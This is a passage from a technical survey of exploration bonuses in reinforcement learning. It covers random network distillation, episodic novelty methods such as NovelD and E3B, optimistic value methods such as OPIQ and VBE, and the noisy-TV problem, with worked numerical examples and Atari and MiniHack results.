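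The method normalizes both the observations and the bonus. It subtracts the running mean from each part of the observation, divides by the running standard deviation and clips the result to between −5 and 5. The target network's weights are fixed, so without this step its outputs might hardly differ from one frame to the next. The method also divides the bonus by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the bonus returns, which are the discounted sums of the bonuses that follow each step. The same settings can then work across games and stages of training. If this divisor falls along with the prediction errors, the normalized bonus shrinks more slowly than the errors do.

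### Two value estimates for one policy

Burda and colleagues trained the agent with PPO, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. It makes an action more likely if the return was higher than the agent's value estimate, and less likely if it was lower. Their network has two value heads, or separate output layers. One outputs V_E, an estimate of the return from the game's own reward, and the other outputs V_I, an estimate of the return from the bonus. The return from the combined reward is the sum of these two returns, so the total estimate is V = V_E + V_I.

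Separate heads allow separate discount factors. Burda and colleagues used 0.999 for the game's reward and 0.99 for the bonus. A reward 500 steps away keeps 61 per cent of its value at 0.999 but less than 1 per cent at 0.99. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are hundreds of steps apart, raising the factor for the game's reward from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score. Raising the factor for the bonus as well lowered the score.

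The heads can also treat the end of a game differently. The return from game reward stops at "game over", but the return from the bonus continues into the next game. Suppose a jump succeeds one time in five and leads to new rooms worth a bonus return of 10, while staying in the safe part of the level is worth 3. If the bonus return stopped at death, jumping would be worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the agent would stay. If it continues, and starting again is worth 2.5, jumping is worth 2 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 4, so the agent would jump. An agent that dies then loses only the time it takes to replay familiar ground. Applying the same rule to game reward would be risky, because an agent could collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

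In the experiments, agents found more rooms when the bonus return continued past game over, though their average score was about the same. When both returns stopped at game over, agents with two value heads did slightly worse than agents with one. So the gain came from treating the two rewards differently, not from the extra head itself.

The value estimates are separate, but the agent has a single policy, which PPO trains on the two signals combined. Deleting the bonus head at the end of training would not change the policy's choices.

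### Montezuma's Revenge in 2018

Agents with this bonus reached an average final score of 8,152 in Montezuma's Revenge, compared with 2,497 for PPO without a bonus and 4,753 for the average human. In the same set-up, Burda and colleagues also tried a forward-model bonus, whose predictor had to output the random features of the next frame. Agents with that bonus reached only 400, partly because they kept crossing between two rooms at a point where they could not predict the outcome.

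In one longer experiment, a run visited all 24 rooms of the first level, completed the level once and reached a best score of 17,500. Agents trained only on the bonus still found more than half the rooms.

Scale accounts for part of this. Most of the runs lasted 1.97 billion frames, about 20 times as many as the 100 million in which the pseudo-count agents reached 3,439. The plain PPO score also shows that 2,500 points no longer required a bonus by 2018. The comparison with PPO at equal length is fairer, and there the bonus more than tripled the score. In five other hard games the results were mixed:

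| Game | With the bonus | PPO alone | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 6,464 |

The bonus worked for short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not for plans that span a whole level. The first level of Montezuma's Revenge has six doors and four keys, and each key works once. The player must save two keys for the last two doors and give up the immediate rewards behind easier doors. The agents seldom did this, because the bonus for saving keys was too small to make up for the lost reward.

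Burda and colleagues also noticed that agents often started interacting with dangerous objects once they had collected all the reward they could reliably get. In Montezuma's Revenge, they jumped back and forth over a moving skull. A possible reason is that such moments are hard to reach, so they stay rare in the agent's experience and their bonus stays relatively high.

### Rarity, surprise and ignorance

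A count measures how rarely the agent has visited a state. A forward model's error measures surprise, the gap between what happened and what the model predicted. *An Exploration of Embodied Visual Exploration* (2020) makes the same distinction between novelty, which leads the agent to unvisited states, and curiosity, which leads it to states that are hard to predict. Random network distillation is meant to measure epistemic uncertainty, or how much more the predictor could learn from further examples like the current one.

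These three quantities usually rise and fall together, but not always:

| Situation | Count of positions | Forward-model error | Random network distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sight of a strange new room | high bonus | high bonus | high bonus |
| New stretch of a corridor that looks the same throughout | high bonus | low bonus | low bonus |
| Thousandth toss of a coin that always lands in the same place | low bonus | high bonus | low bonus |

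The forward model has to predict whether the coin will land heads or tails, so it will always be wrong about half the time. The predictor in random network distillation receives the picture of the coin after it has landed. It has trained on hundreds of pictures of both sides, so its error is low whichever side lands up.

Yuan (2022), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, groups random network distillation with the methods based on prediction error. This describes how the bonus is computed, but in practice the bonus behaves more like a visit count, and later designers have used it as one.

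### The bonuses on a common agent

Each of these methods appeared with its own learning algorithm, length of training and choice of games, so the published scores do not show which bonus is best. Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, tested them all on the same agent, an improved DQN called Rainbow. They tuned each bonus on Montezuma's Revenge and trained the agent for 200 million frames per game, with five runs per method. For comparison, they also tested exploration by random steps and NoisyNets, which adds noise to the network's weights instead of a bonus to the reward.

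In Montezuma's Revenge, random steps did badly, while the other methods consistently reached 2,500 points and often scored higher. The 2016 pseudo-count reached about 5,000 and matched the newer bonuses.

That ranking did not hold in other games. In five of six hard exploration games, random steps did about as well as the bonuses, and in Gravitar random steps did clearly better. Experimenters originally called these games hard because a plain DQN with random steps failed at them. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that later progress may have come from better learning algorithms rather than better exploration. Venture and Private Eye were among the hard games they tested, so the large gaps between the bonus and plain PPO in those games may partly reflect the choice of PPO.

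When reward is already easy to find, a bonus mostly distracts the agent from it. In all but one of the easier games, the pseudo-count bonus did worse than random steps. The curiosity module and random network distillation only matched random steps. The earlier A3C experiments with pseudo-counts had similar results.

The benchmark is less conclusive about random network distillation. Ali Taïga and colleagues used its bonus formula without the other techniques that Burda and colleagues had found important, and trained for about a tenth as long. They fixed the number of frames to measure how quickly agents learn, so their results don't show which method would do best with ten times the data.

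### Bonuses that reset every episode

All the bonuses so far measure lifelong novelty, which counts what the agent did in every earlier episode. Episodic novelty resets at the start of each episode, so a room the agent crossed in the last episode is new again in the next. *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) credits Stanton and Clune with first making this distinction. The distinction matters most when the environment changes between episodes, for example when a program generates a new maze each time.

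NovelD, short for novelty difference, combines the two. If e(s) is the error from random network distillation in state s, its bonus for moving from s to s′ is

bonus = max( e(s′) − α · e(s), 0 ) × 1[Nₑ(s′) = 1]

Nₑ(s′) is the number of visits to s′ in the current episode, including this one. The last factor is 1 on the first visit and 0 afterwards, so the agent cannot earn the bonus again by stepping back and forth. The first factor rewards moving from a familiar state to a less familiar one. Suppose the errors in five consecutive cells of a corridor are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9. With α = 1, the four moves earn 0, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.1, so most of the bonus comes from the move into unexplored cells. With α = 0.5, the value in *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022), they earn 0.05, 0.15, 0.7 and 0.5.

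*BeBold* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses an earlier version with α = 1 and treats the error as a stand-in for 1/N. Within 120 million steps, it solved all 12 difficult tasks it was tested on in MiniGrid, a set of small mazes with doors, keys and obstacles that change every episode. Random network distillation alone scored above zero on two of these tasks, and the curiosity module on one. *NovelD* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) reports that the later version also beat random network distillation in several Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge. *Automated Rewards via LLM-Generated Progress Functions* (2024) replaced NovelD's prediction error with counts based on a measure of task progress written by a language model, and the agents needed fewer samples on MiniGrid.

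The first-visit factor was essential. Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, removed the episodic count from NovelD and two similar methods, and all three failed to learn. But episodic counts have the same weakness as any exact count. NovelD failed in MiniHack, a set of tasks based on the dungeon game NetHack, because each observation includes a clock, so every state is new and the factor is always 1. Counting only the agent's position fixed this for navigation tasks, and counting only the game's text messages fixed it for tasks that involve using objects, but neither worked for both.

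Their alternative, E3B, needs no exact matches. It takes features φ from an inverse model like the one in the curiosity module and computes

bonus = φ(s)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s), with C = Σ φ(sᵢ) φ(sᵢ)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the earlier states sᵢ of the current episode. I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number that keeps C invertible. If each state had its own feature, equal to 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere, the bonus after n earlier visits would be 1/(n + λ). With λ = 1, the bonus would be 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the second and 0.33 on the third.

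The formula also works for states that are only partly alike. Suppose there are two features, λ = 1, and the agent has seen the features (1, 0) nine times in this episode. Then C has 10 and 1 on its diagonal. Another state with features (1, 0) gets a bonus of 0.1, one with (0, 1) gets 1, and one with (0.6, 0.8) gets 0.036 + 0.64 = 0.676.

Across 16 MiniHack tasks, E3B did clearly better than NovelD, the curiosity module and random network distillation. It did significantly worse when Henaff and colleagues replaced the learned features with random ones or computed C over the agent's whole life instead of one episode.

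Designers of language models have since used these measures. *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR* (2026) compares three of them in training a small language model to solve mathematics problems. Average test scores differed by less than two points across the measures: 48.93 with random network distillation, 48.06 with an elliptical bonus over past correct answers, and 47.37 with a bonus for distance from the nearest earlier answers. Training without a bonus gave 45.63, or 47.28 with four times as many steps. Adding the bonus directly to the usual reward, however, made results worse.

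### What each kind of novelty can teach

Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu (2023), in *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs*, compared the two kinds directly. In their main test the agent had to cross a series of rooms with walls of lava. The lifelong bonus was 1/√N for each position on the map, and the episodic bonus was 1 for the first visit to a position in an episode. They varied the number of different maps, with five runs for each setting:

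| Number of maps | Reward with lifelong bonus | Reward with episodic bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.78 |
| unlimited | 0.00 | 0.87 |

When an agent trains on many maps, the lifelong bonus for visiting the top left corner soon runs out, even though the goal may be in that corner on the next map. The episodic bonus rewards the agent for searching the corner again.

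On a single map with many corridors, the result reversed, with 0.96 for the lifelong bonus and 0.10 for the episodic one. If an episode is long enough for only one corridor, every corridor earns the same episodic bonus, and the agent has no reason to try a different one next time. The lifelong bonus runs out in one corridor, which gives the agent a reason to try another. Montezuma's Revenge, which never changes, fits this pattern, since random network distillation did well there and E3B did badly.

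A lifelong novelty bonus can still work when the map changes. When Henaff and colleagues counted text messages instead of positions, the lifelong bonus reached 0.99 even with unlimited maps. A message that a door has opened is a sign of progress on any map, so the agent could learn its value once and use it everywhere. The bonus's success depends on whether the features that earn it are equally valuable from one map to the next.

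Multiplying the two bonuses gave 0.83 with unlimited maps and 0.91 on the corridor map, close to the better bonus in each case. Across the 16 MiniHack tasks, E3B multiplied by random network distillation or NovelD outperformed E3B alone. Adding the bonuses did not meaningfully improve results, probably because the lifelong bonus fades during training, leaving a sum that is almost entirely episodic.

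The two kinds of bonus also reward different policies. A lifelong bonus rewards a series of policies, each only until the states it leads to become familiar. An episodic bonus rewards the agent throughout training for covering as much of the current map as possible. Training can therefore reinforce a general habit of searching, provided the agent can tell where it has already been. Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, found that E3B greatly helped some agents with memory but lowered the score of one without it.

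NovelD's bonus still fades over training because it includes the error from random network distillation. E3B's bonus doesn't fade, so unless the designer reduces it, the agent learns throughout training to maximize the task's reward plus coverage of the map. The best policy for that sum may differ from the best policy for the task.

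## How a bonus reaches states that were never visited

When a designer adds a novelty bonus to the reward, the agent receives the bonus for a state only when it reaches that state. It has therefore received no bonus from a state it has never visited, however large the first one would be. The agent can assign such a state a high value before visiting it only if training on other states happens to raise the estimate.

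### A corridor with an unvisited end

An agent can step left or right in a corridor of five cells, numbered from left to right. It starts in cell 1. There is no extrinsic reward yet, but entering a cell for the N-th time gives a bonus of 1/√N. The agent has entered cell 4 four times, most recently for a bonus of 0.5, and has turned back each time without entering cell 5. It has visited cells 1 to 3 so often that their bonuses are negligible.

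With γ = 0.9 and a learning rate of 1, the estimate for stepping right from cell 3 becomes 0.5. Bootstrapping carries this back towards the start, giving 0.45 for stepping right from cell 2 and 0.405 from cell 1. The agent therefore heads for cell 4, although nothing on the way pays it. Turning back from cell 4 leads to cell 3, where the best estimate is 0.5, so the estimate for turning back is 0.45. No update has touched the step from cell 4 to cell 5, and its estimate depends on how the agent stores its values:

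| How the agent stores its values | Right from cells 1, 2, 3 | Right from cell 4 (never tried) | Left from cell 4 | Choice in cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table that starts at zero | 0.405, 0.45, 0.50 | 0 | 0.45 | turn back |
| Network that fits a straight line | 0.405, 0.45, 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.45 | go on |
| Same network, with extrinsic reward near the start | 0.90, 0.70, 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.45 | turn back |

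With the table, the agent turns back, enters cell 4 again and collects another bonus. Each bonus is smaller than the last but none is zero, so turning back always has a higher estimated value than going on to cell 5, and a strictly greedy agent never enters cell 5.

In the other two rows, the network fits a line to the estimates for cells 1 to 3 and extends it to cell 4. In the second row, these estimates rise along the corridor, so the agent continues. The third row adds extrinsic rewards of 0.27 and 0.25 for stepping right from cells 1 and 2. The estimates now fall along the corridor, so the agent turns back, although the bonus in cell 4 is the same. The extrapolated value also affects cell 3, because the next update for cell 3 uses the highest estimate in cell 4. In the second row, that update raises the estimate for stepping right from cell 3 to 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.55, or about 1.0.

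Random steps eventually take the agent to cell 5. If it acts at random on one step in ten, it will try going right about once in 20 visits to cell 4. It then receives a bonus of 1 in cell 5, and from then on it has a high estimate for that step. Wahab, Kumaraswamy and White (2026), in *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect retroactive, because a reward bonus encourages the agent to return to a place but gives it no reason to go there the first time. They call the missing property "first-visit optimism".

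Rashid and colleagues identify the same gap in agents that combine a DQN with pseudo-counts. UCB-H, the table-based algorithm with a proven bound, avoids it because every untried action starts at the highest possible value. The DQN agents use the bonus from such algorithms but not the high starting values.

### Why high starting values fade in a network

Designers can easily make a network's outputs start high, for example by raising the bias, a constant that the last layer adds to every output. Rashid and colleagues set this bias to 3 in ten networks and trained them on a few data points in a simple regression task. Away from the data, the trained networks' outputs differed greatly from one another, so there was no way to predict where they would stay high.

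A network with one weight and one bias is enough to show the cause. Its output is wx + b, with w = 0 and b = 3 at the start, so it outputs an optimistic 3 for every input. Gradient descent then trains it to output 0 at x = 1. Each training step changes w and b by the same amount, so they end at w = −1.5 and b = 1.5, which gives 0 at x = 1. Among the unvisited inputs, the output is still an optimistic 3 at x = −1, but it has dropped to 1.5 at x = 0 and to a pessimistic −1.5 at x = 2.

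An older method shifts the rewards instead of the starting values. Machado, Srinivasan and Bowling (2014), in *Domain-Independent Optimistic Initialization for Reinforcement Learning*, divide every reward by the size of the first nonzero one and then subtract 1 − γ at every step. With discounting, these subtractions total 1 over an endless run, so an estimate of zero amounts to expecting one more reward the size of the first. They tested the method with a linear estimate, a weighted sum of 28,672 features of the screen. The method sped up learning in Freeway, but in Private Eye the agent took much longer to learn that certain states were bad. In a linear estimate, a weight changes only when its feature is present, so the estimate stays optimistic about features the agent has never seen, whereas in a deep network an update for one state can also change the estimates for states the agent has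 never visited.

The same problem can affect the bonus itself. Choshen and colleagues' DORA method derives its bonus from a value that starts at 1 and falls with each visit to a state. When a network stores this value, the value also falls at states the agent has not visited. Rashid and colleagues found that the resulting bonus soon disappeared.

### OPIQ: adding the bonus outside the network

Their own remedy leaves the network alone and adds optimism to its output. They call it OPIQ, for Optimistic Pessimistically Initialised Q-learning:

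Q⁺(s, a) = Q(s, a) + C / (N(s, a) + 1)^M

Q is the network's output, which starts near zero, a pessimistic value if no reward is negative. N(s, a) is the count or pseudo-count, C sets the size of the added term, and M sets how fast it shrinks. With M = 2, the term is C before the first visit, C/4 after one and C/9 after two. If no reward exceeds 1 and Q is not negative, C = 1/(1 − γ) guarantees that the value given to an untried action is at least the maximum possible discounted return.

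OPIQ's formula is modeled on UCB-H, which in effect adds the highest possible total reward, H, to the value of untried actions and nothing to the others. A network cannot replace an old estimate in one training step, so OPIQ removes the added value over several visits.

OPIQ uses Q⁺ both to choose actions and to bootstrap. The corridor, with values in a table, C = 1 and M = 2, shows what each use contributes. In cell 4, the untried step right has a Q⁺ of 0 + 1 = 1. Turning back, which the agent has done four times, has a Q⁺ of 0.45 + 1/25 = 0.49. The agent therefore goes right the next time it visits cell 4, without waiting for a random step.

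Bootstrapping with Q⁺ passes the value of the untried last step back to earlier cells. The estimate for stepping right from cell 3 becomes 0.5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4, and later updates carry the increase back to cell 1. An agent that used Q⁺ only to choose actions would still try the last step once it reached cell 4, but only the reward bonus would lead it there.

### What the theorem covers

Rashid and colleagues prove that when values are stored in a table, OPIQ's regret grows no faster than UCB-H's if M is at least 1. The proof works because OPIQ's estimates are never lower than those UCB-H would compute, so they are still optimistic, and because the extra optimism adds up to little. With M = 2, it totals less than 1.65H for each action in each state at each step of the episode, however long training lasts.

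For M between 0 and 1, the bound has an additional term proportional to T^(1−M), where T is the total number of steps. With M = 0.1, increasing T by a factor of 1,000 makes this term about 500 times as large, so the agent may keep exploring familiar actions for a very long time.

The guarantee fails if the agent chooses actions by Q alone. In the earlier two-action example, half of the agents never try right, and each loses 0.9 per episode for as long as it runs, so its regret grows linearly. A non-negative reward bonus doesn't help, because only left receives it, which makes left look even better. Optimistic bootstrapping doesn't help either, because it also changes only the estimate for the action taken.

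The reward bonus is still needed when outcomes are random. Suppose left now gives a reward of 1 with 10 per cent probability and otherwise nothing, while right always gives 0.05. Left is twice as good on average. With C = 1, M = 2 and no reward bonus, left's Q⁺ after four failures is 1/25 = 0.04, which is below 0.05, so the agent never tries left again. The first four tries all fail in 66 per cent of runs (0.9⁴). A reward bonus of the 1/√N kind shrinks more slowly, so the agent tries left more times.

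### How much the added term helped

Rashid and colleagues first tested OPIQ on a chain of 100 states. The agent starts near the left end, close to a reward of 0.001, and has 109 steps to reach a reward of 1 at the right end. The action that moves right varies randomly from state to state, so repeating one action does not work. Over 20 runs per method, OPIQ clearly did best, and the DQN with only a reward bonus did not reliably find the goal. Raising the final bias to 1 helped a good deal here, but subtracting a constant from the rewards failed in every configuration.

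The second test was a maze that the agent saw as a 24 × 24 pixel image, with a reward of 10 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. Over a million steps and eight runs per method, only OPIQ and its reduced versions found the goal. Raising the bias had very little effect in this test. Random network distillation did poorly because the image changes little from one position to the next.

One reduced version used Q⁺ to choose actions but not to bootstrap. It differed from the DQN with a reward bonus only in how it chose actions, yet it found the goal and the DQN did not. The full method also worked best with a much larger C for choosing actions (100) than for bootstrapping (0.01). Leaving out the bootstrapping term mainly made results less stable. Removing the reward bonus hurt performance more, even though the maze has no randomness. Rashid and colleagues suspect that the bonus also makes learning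 easier in some way that doesn't depend on randomness.

In Montezuma's Revenge, over four runs per method, OPIQ reliably explored 12 rooms in 50 million frames and scored significantly higher than the alternatives in the same set-up. Bellemare and colleagues had already reported 15 rooms after the same number of frames in a different set-up. The tuning also favoured OPIQ. On the chain, Rashid and colleagues picked its best result from 48 combinations of settings, compared with 6 for the raised bias. The extra tuning could exaggerate a difference in scores, but it is less likely to explain the maze results, where the other methods never found the goal.

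### Optimism from random value functions

Counts are one source of value outside the trained network, and fixed random networks are another. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) train an ensemble, a set of networks that learn the same task side by side. They add a prior function, a second network with random weights that never change, to each network's output. The sum is the value estimate, and training adjusts only the first network until the sum fits the data.

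In the corridor, one member's prior might contribute 0.8 to its estimate for the last step, and another's −0.3. The members' estimates converge for steps the agent has often taken, but they still differ for the last step because there is no data on it. At the start of each episode, the agent picks one member at random and acts greedily on its estimates for the whole episode. When it picks a member with a high estimate for the last step, it walks the whole corridor to get there.

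Random priors can make an agent seek novelty even when there is no reward, because it takes the action with the highest estimated value, and the highest of several random numbers tends to be positive. If the priors for two actions are independent, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the higher one averages 0.56. Without priors, an ensemble trained with no reward may learn to output zero everywhere.

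Osband and colleagues tested this on a grid of N rows in which the agent falls one row per step and must move right every time to earn a reward of 1 on the last step. The moves right carry penalties totaling 0.01, and every other policy earns zero or less. Random exploration needs on the order of 2^N episodes, more than 10¹⁸ for N = 60. Ensembles of 20 members with priors solved grids of up to 60 rows within the limit of 500,000 episodes, and their learning time grew roughly in proportion to N³. Ensembles without priors did not scale this way. In a task where the agent had to swing up a pole and balance it, only the ensemble with priors earned a positive reward.

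Rashid and colleagues later found that the same method did poorly in their maze and scored well below their own method, OPIQ, in Montezuma's Revenge. On the grid, Osband and colleagues had found that count-based methods scaled much worse than theirs, even with perfect counts. Each group's method did better on that group's tasks, so it is unclear which is better in general.

Wahab and colleagues rearrange the update for the trained part and show that a prior p acts on it like an extra reward of γp(s′, a′) − p(s, a). This has the same form as the extra reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which in a table acts only as an initial guess of the values. The prior likewise biases the agent only where data are scarce, because it cancels out elsewhere.

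### When proofs extend beyond tables

With a linear estimate, a designer can compute a bonus for an action nobody has tried. *Understanding Gap-Dependent Regret for Optimism-Based Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) analyses a bonus of β√(φᵀΣ⁻¹φ), where φ lists d features of the state and action and Σ summarizes the features seen so far. Before any data arrive, Σ is the identity matrix divided by H², so the bonus is βH times the length of φ. Since β is at least √d and the length is at least 1/√d, the bonus is at least H, the highest possible total reward. Every action therefore starts with enough optimism, as in UCB-H.

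Ishfaq, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Randomized Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with General Value Function Approximation*, use noise instead of a bonus to make value estimates optimistic. Their algorithm adds random numbers to the stored rewards, fits a value function to the result, repeats this several times and uses the highest estimate. If each fit has a 16 per cent chance of being optimistic at some state, the highest of 20 fits has a 97 per cent chance of being optimistic there. They prove that regret grows with √T for suitable linear problems.

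The proof extends to other function classes under several assumptions. One assumption is that the noise moves the fitted values far enough to give each fit a fair chance of being optimistic. Linear estimates satisfy it, but for a deep network, whether it holds is much of what a designer would want to know.

### Two methods from 2026

Wahab and colleagues propose an add-on called VBE (Value Bonuses with Ensemble errors). The agent chooses the action with the highest q(s, a) + c·b(s, a), where q is the ordinary value estimate, b is the bonus and c sets its scale. To compute b, VBE generates fixed random value functions and trains a second network to match each one. The bonus is the largest remaining error.

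Random network distillation also uses errors against a random target, but it computes them from the image of a state, which the agent has only after reaching that state. VBE computes the error for a state and an action together, so the agent can compare all actions in its current state before taking one. The second networks also learn by bootstrapping, using rewards chosen so that the fixed function gives the correct values. This lets uncertainty about later states affect the bonus in the current state.

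The clearest test was a similar grid with no reward and a separate table entry for each state, so that learning about one state could not affect another. At size 50, the grid has 1,275 reachable states. VBE visited all of them within 10,000 episodes, even with a single random function. Random network distillation reached about 300 quickly, then found new ones only slowly. The two methods were much closer on six Atari games, and in Pitfall! random network distillation was slightly ahead. The Atari results come from only three runs each, but they suggest that the lack of first-visit optimism matters less in games where a network can generalize.

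VBE's errors also come from networks, so training on visited states can shrink the errors in unvisited states. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues studied this problem in ensembles in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026). On a small regression task, ensembles with ordinary random networks as priors lost their uncertainty in the gaps between groups of data points. These priors were almost straight lines, so a few points could determine them everywhere.

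They replaced these priors with random sums of cosine waves that have a length scale ℓ. The prior's values at two inputs have a correlation of 0.61 when the inputs are ℓ apart, but only 0.01 when they are 3ℓ apart. Data at one point therefore remove uncertainty nearby but hardly affect it further away. By choosing ℓ, the designer sets how far familiarity spreads, provided that distance between inputs is a sensible measure of similarity.

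Diaz-Bone and colleagues also found that the extra reward implied by a prior is harmful in deep networks, because it acts as noise in the training targets and bootstrapping spreads it. Their algorithm, DEVOTE, therefore learns the task's value and the uncertainty in separate networks. It also partly resets the exploring networks from time to time. In a U-shaped maze without rewards, an agent without these resets eventually stopped reaching new places because its network could no longer adapt as the frontier moved.

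### What the designer controls

An agent can appear to explore well because its untrained network happens to assign high values to the right states. In a task called River Swim, the agent must move against a current to reach the larger reward, which the standard version places at the highest input value. Wahab and colleagues noticed that randomly initialized networks often output higher values for higher inputs, so they favour the correct direction before any training. This made ensembles with priors look better than they were, so Wahab and colleagues reversed the numbering of the states.

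The designer of a reward bonus sets how much the agent receives for reaching a state, but how far that value spreads to unvisited states depends on the network, its starting weights and the data so far. If the bonus is instead added outside the network, the designer can also control how far it spreads, but must decide which states count as similar. When Rashid and colleagues divided the inputs of their regression task into 50 bins for counting, nearly every point away from the data received a bonus, whereas with 6 bins only distant points did.

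Finer counting is not always better, because an agent can sometimes correctly infer the value of a state it hasn't visited. Suppose an agent has often tried doses of 1 and 10 units and knows that the payoff changes linearly with the dose. It can work out the payoff for 5 units without trying it, but the count for 5 is zero, so the bonus is at its maximum. Osband and colleagues object to count bonuses because a rarely seen state doesn't necessarily have an uncertain value.

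OPIQ adds its bonus outside the network when choosing actions, but it also includes the bonus in the training targets, so the network learns values that contain it. In VBE, the main value network trains only on the task's own reward, and the bonus affects it only through the experiences the agent collects. If the designer stops adding the bonus, VBE's main network has no bonus to unlearn, unlike OPIQ's network or any network trained on a reward bonus.

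## Why unpredictable states can stay attractive forever

A novelty bonus should shrink as the agent gains experience, but some states stay unpredictable however often the agent visits them. In the noisy-TV problem, the bonus never falls to zero because the prediction error behind it is aleatoric, meaning it comes from randomness that no amount of data would remove. The agent keeps returning to the source of the randomness, such as a television that changes channels at random, even though it has nothing left to learn there.

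A coin toss shows why the error persists. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best possible prediction is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 on the first toss and on the millionth. The bonus also persists if it is based on surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the outcome. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) points out that a perfect model's average surprise equals the entropy of the outcome, a measure of its randomness, which is 1 bit per toss for a fair coin. The agent will therefore seek out whatever is most random.

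Even a small permanent bonus can outweigh the task's reward. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 0.01 on every step forever is worth 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. A reward of 1 at a goal 100 steps away is worth only 0.37, so an agent that estimates both values correctly will stay with the television.

Burda and colleagues note that missing information can have the same effect as true randomness. If a door opens on a timer the agent cannot see, the timing looks random to the agent.

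### From white noise to a television in a maze

Pathak and colleagues take the television example from a 2010 article by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. An agent watches a screen of white noise, where every frame is new and no model can predict any pixel. According to *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026), Schmidhuber had already worked on the underlying problem in 1991, rewarding an agent for prediction error in one paper and for improving its predictions in another.

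Burda and colleagues put the television in a 3D maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It received a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing elsewhere. Agents without a bonus never found the goal, while those with a bonus for forward-model error usually learned to reach it every time.

Then the experimenters added a television and an action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, whether the forward model predicted random features or features from an inverse model. Some agents eventually reached the goal consistently, so the television only delayed them.

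Burda and colleagues designed this maze because they had not seen the problem in the games they tested. But it can occur in games, as it did when agents kept crossing between two rooms in Montezuma's Revenge.

### What distracts each kind of bonus

Although a coin toss and a screen of static are both unpredictable, the agent soon becomes familiar with both faces of the coin but never sees the same static twice.

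| Bonus | Coin toss | New static at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Count of positions | fades | fades |
| Count of images | fades | can stay high |
| Forward-model error | stays high | stays high |
| Random network distillation on images | fades | can stay high for a long time |
| Exact information gain | fades | fades |

A bonus based on position counts fades in front of the television because standing there raises the count. With pseudo-counts or hash codes, however, each frame of static may register as new.

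Random network distillation fails on static because its predictor has not trained on enough similar frames. The target output for each frame is fixed, but the method is meant to reward prediction errors caused by unfamiliar frames. Training on more static would eventually reduce the error, but the agent would only learn what an arbitrary network outputs for static.

*Beyond Surprise* (Le, Do and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a 3D maze where the agent had to find a red box. The agent could watch the television from anywhere in the maze, because one of its four actions replaced its view with a new image of white noise. Over 4 million steps and five runs per method, plain PPO, which received no bonus and so gained nothing by watching, reached an average score of about 0.85. Random network distillation scored lower, and a bonus for disagreement among several forward models didn't beat plain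 PPO.

Le and colleagues then added a memory that learns to reconstruct the prediction errors, and rewarded the agent only for errors the memory could not reconstruct. With this addition, random network distillation scored 0.9, slightly better than no bonus.

Information gain, the amount by which an observation changes the agent's beliefs, fades for both predictable and unpredictable states. Once the agent knows that a screen shows random pixels, it learns nothing new about how the screen works from another frame.

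### Why a remote control defeats the curiosity module

Pathak and colleagues designed their curiosity module to ignore irrelevant randomness. They distinguish things the agent controls, things it cannot control but that affect it (such as a car driven by someone else), and things it neither controls nor is affected by (such as leaves in a breeze). Good features would represent the first two kinds and leave out the third.

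They tested this in the sparse setting of the vest task by filling a fixed region, 40 per cent of the agent's view, with white noise. Agents with the module still learned the task, but agents with a bonus for errors in predicting pixels struggled, although they had solved it without noise. Like the leaves, the static didn't help the inverse model predict the action, so the features could leave the static out.

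A remote control changes this by letting the agent change the picture. The inverse model can detect a button press by comparing the pictures before and after it, so training now pushes the features to represent what is on the screen. The forward model must then predict those features for the next channel, which it cannot do because the agent controls when the channel changes but not which channel comes next. The module has no way to separate the part of the change that the agent controls from the part it doesn't.

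In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) measured the effect in a task where a car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They divided the car's positions and speeds into 100 bins and counted how many bins each agent visited during training, over five runs. With a bonus based on inverse-model features, agents visited 90.9 per cent of the bins. When they added an action that froze the car and replaced the observation with random numbers, coverage fell to 12.8 per cent, the largest drop among the seven methods they tested. With random network distillation, coverage fell from 45.5 to 28.0 per cent.

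### Rewarding improvement instead of error

To make static less attractive, a designer can reward the agent for improving its predictions, which it can't do for static. In the simplest version, the bonus is how much the model's error on a transition drops after it trains on that transition once.

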